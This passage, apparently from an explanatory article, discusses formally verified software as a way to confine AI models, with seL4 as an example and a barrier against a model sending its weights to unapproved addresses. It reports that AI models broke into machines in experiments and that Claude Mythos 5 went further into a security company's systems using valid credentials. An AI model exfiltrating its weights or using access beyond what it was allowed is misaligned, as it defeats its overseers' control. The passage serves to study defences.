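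Their more practical suggestion is to start with properties that are easy to state. For example, engineers could prove that the software around a model prevents every program on a server from connecting to an address outside an approved list, whatever text the model produces. Engineers have verified systems of useful size, notably seL4, the core of an operating system, though verifying its roughly 9,000 lines of code took about 20 person-years. A model confined by such software could still misuse its approved connections, but it couldn't send its weights directly to an unapproved address.

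Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a proof that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Such a proof would rule out many of the flaws that let AI models break into machines in the experiments, but it would not have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from going further into a security company's systems, because the model used valid credentials.
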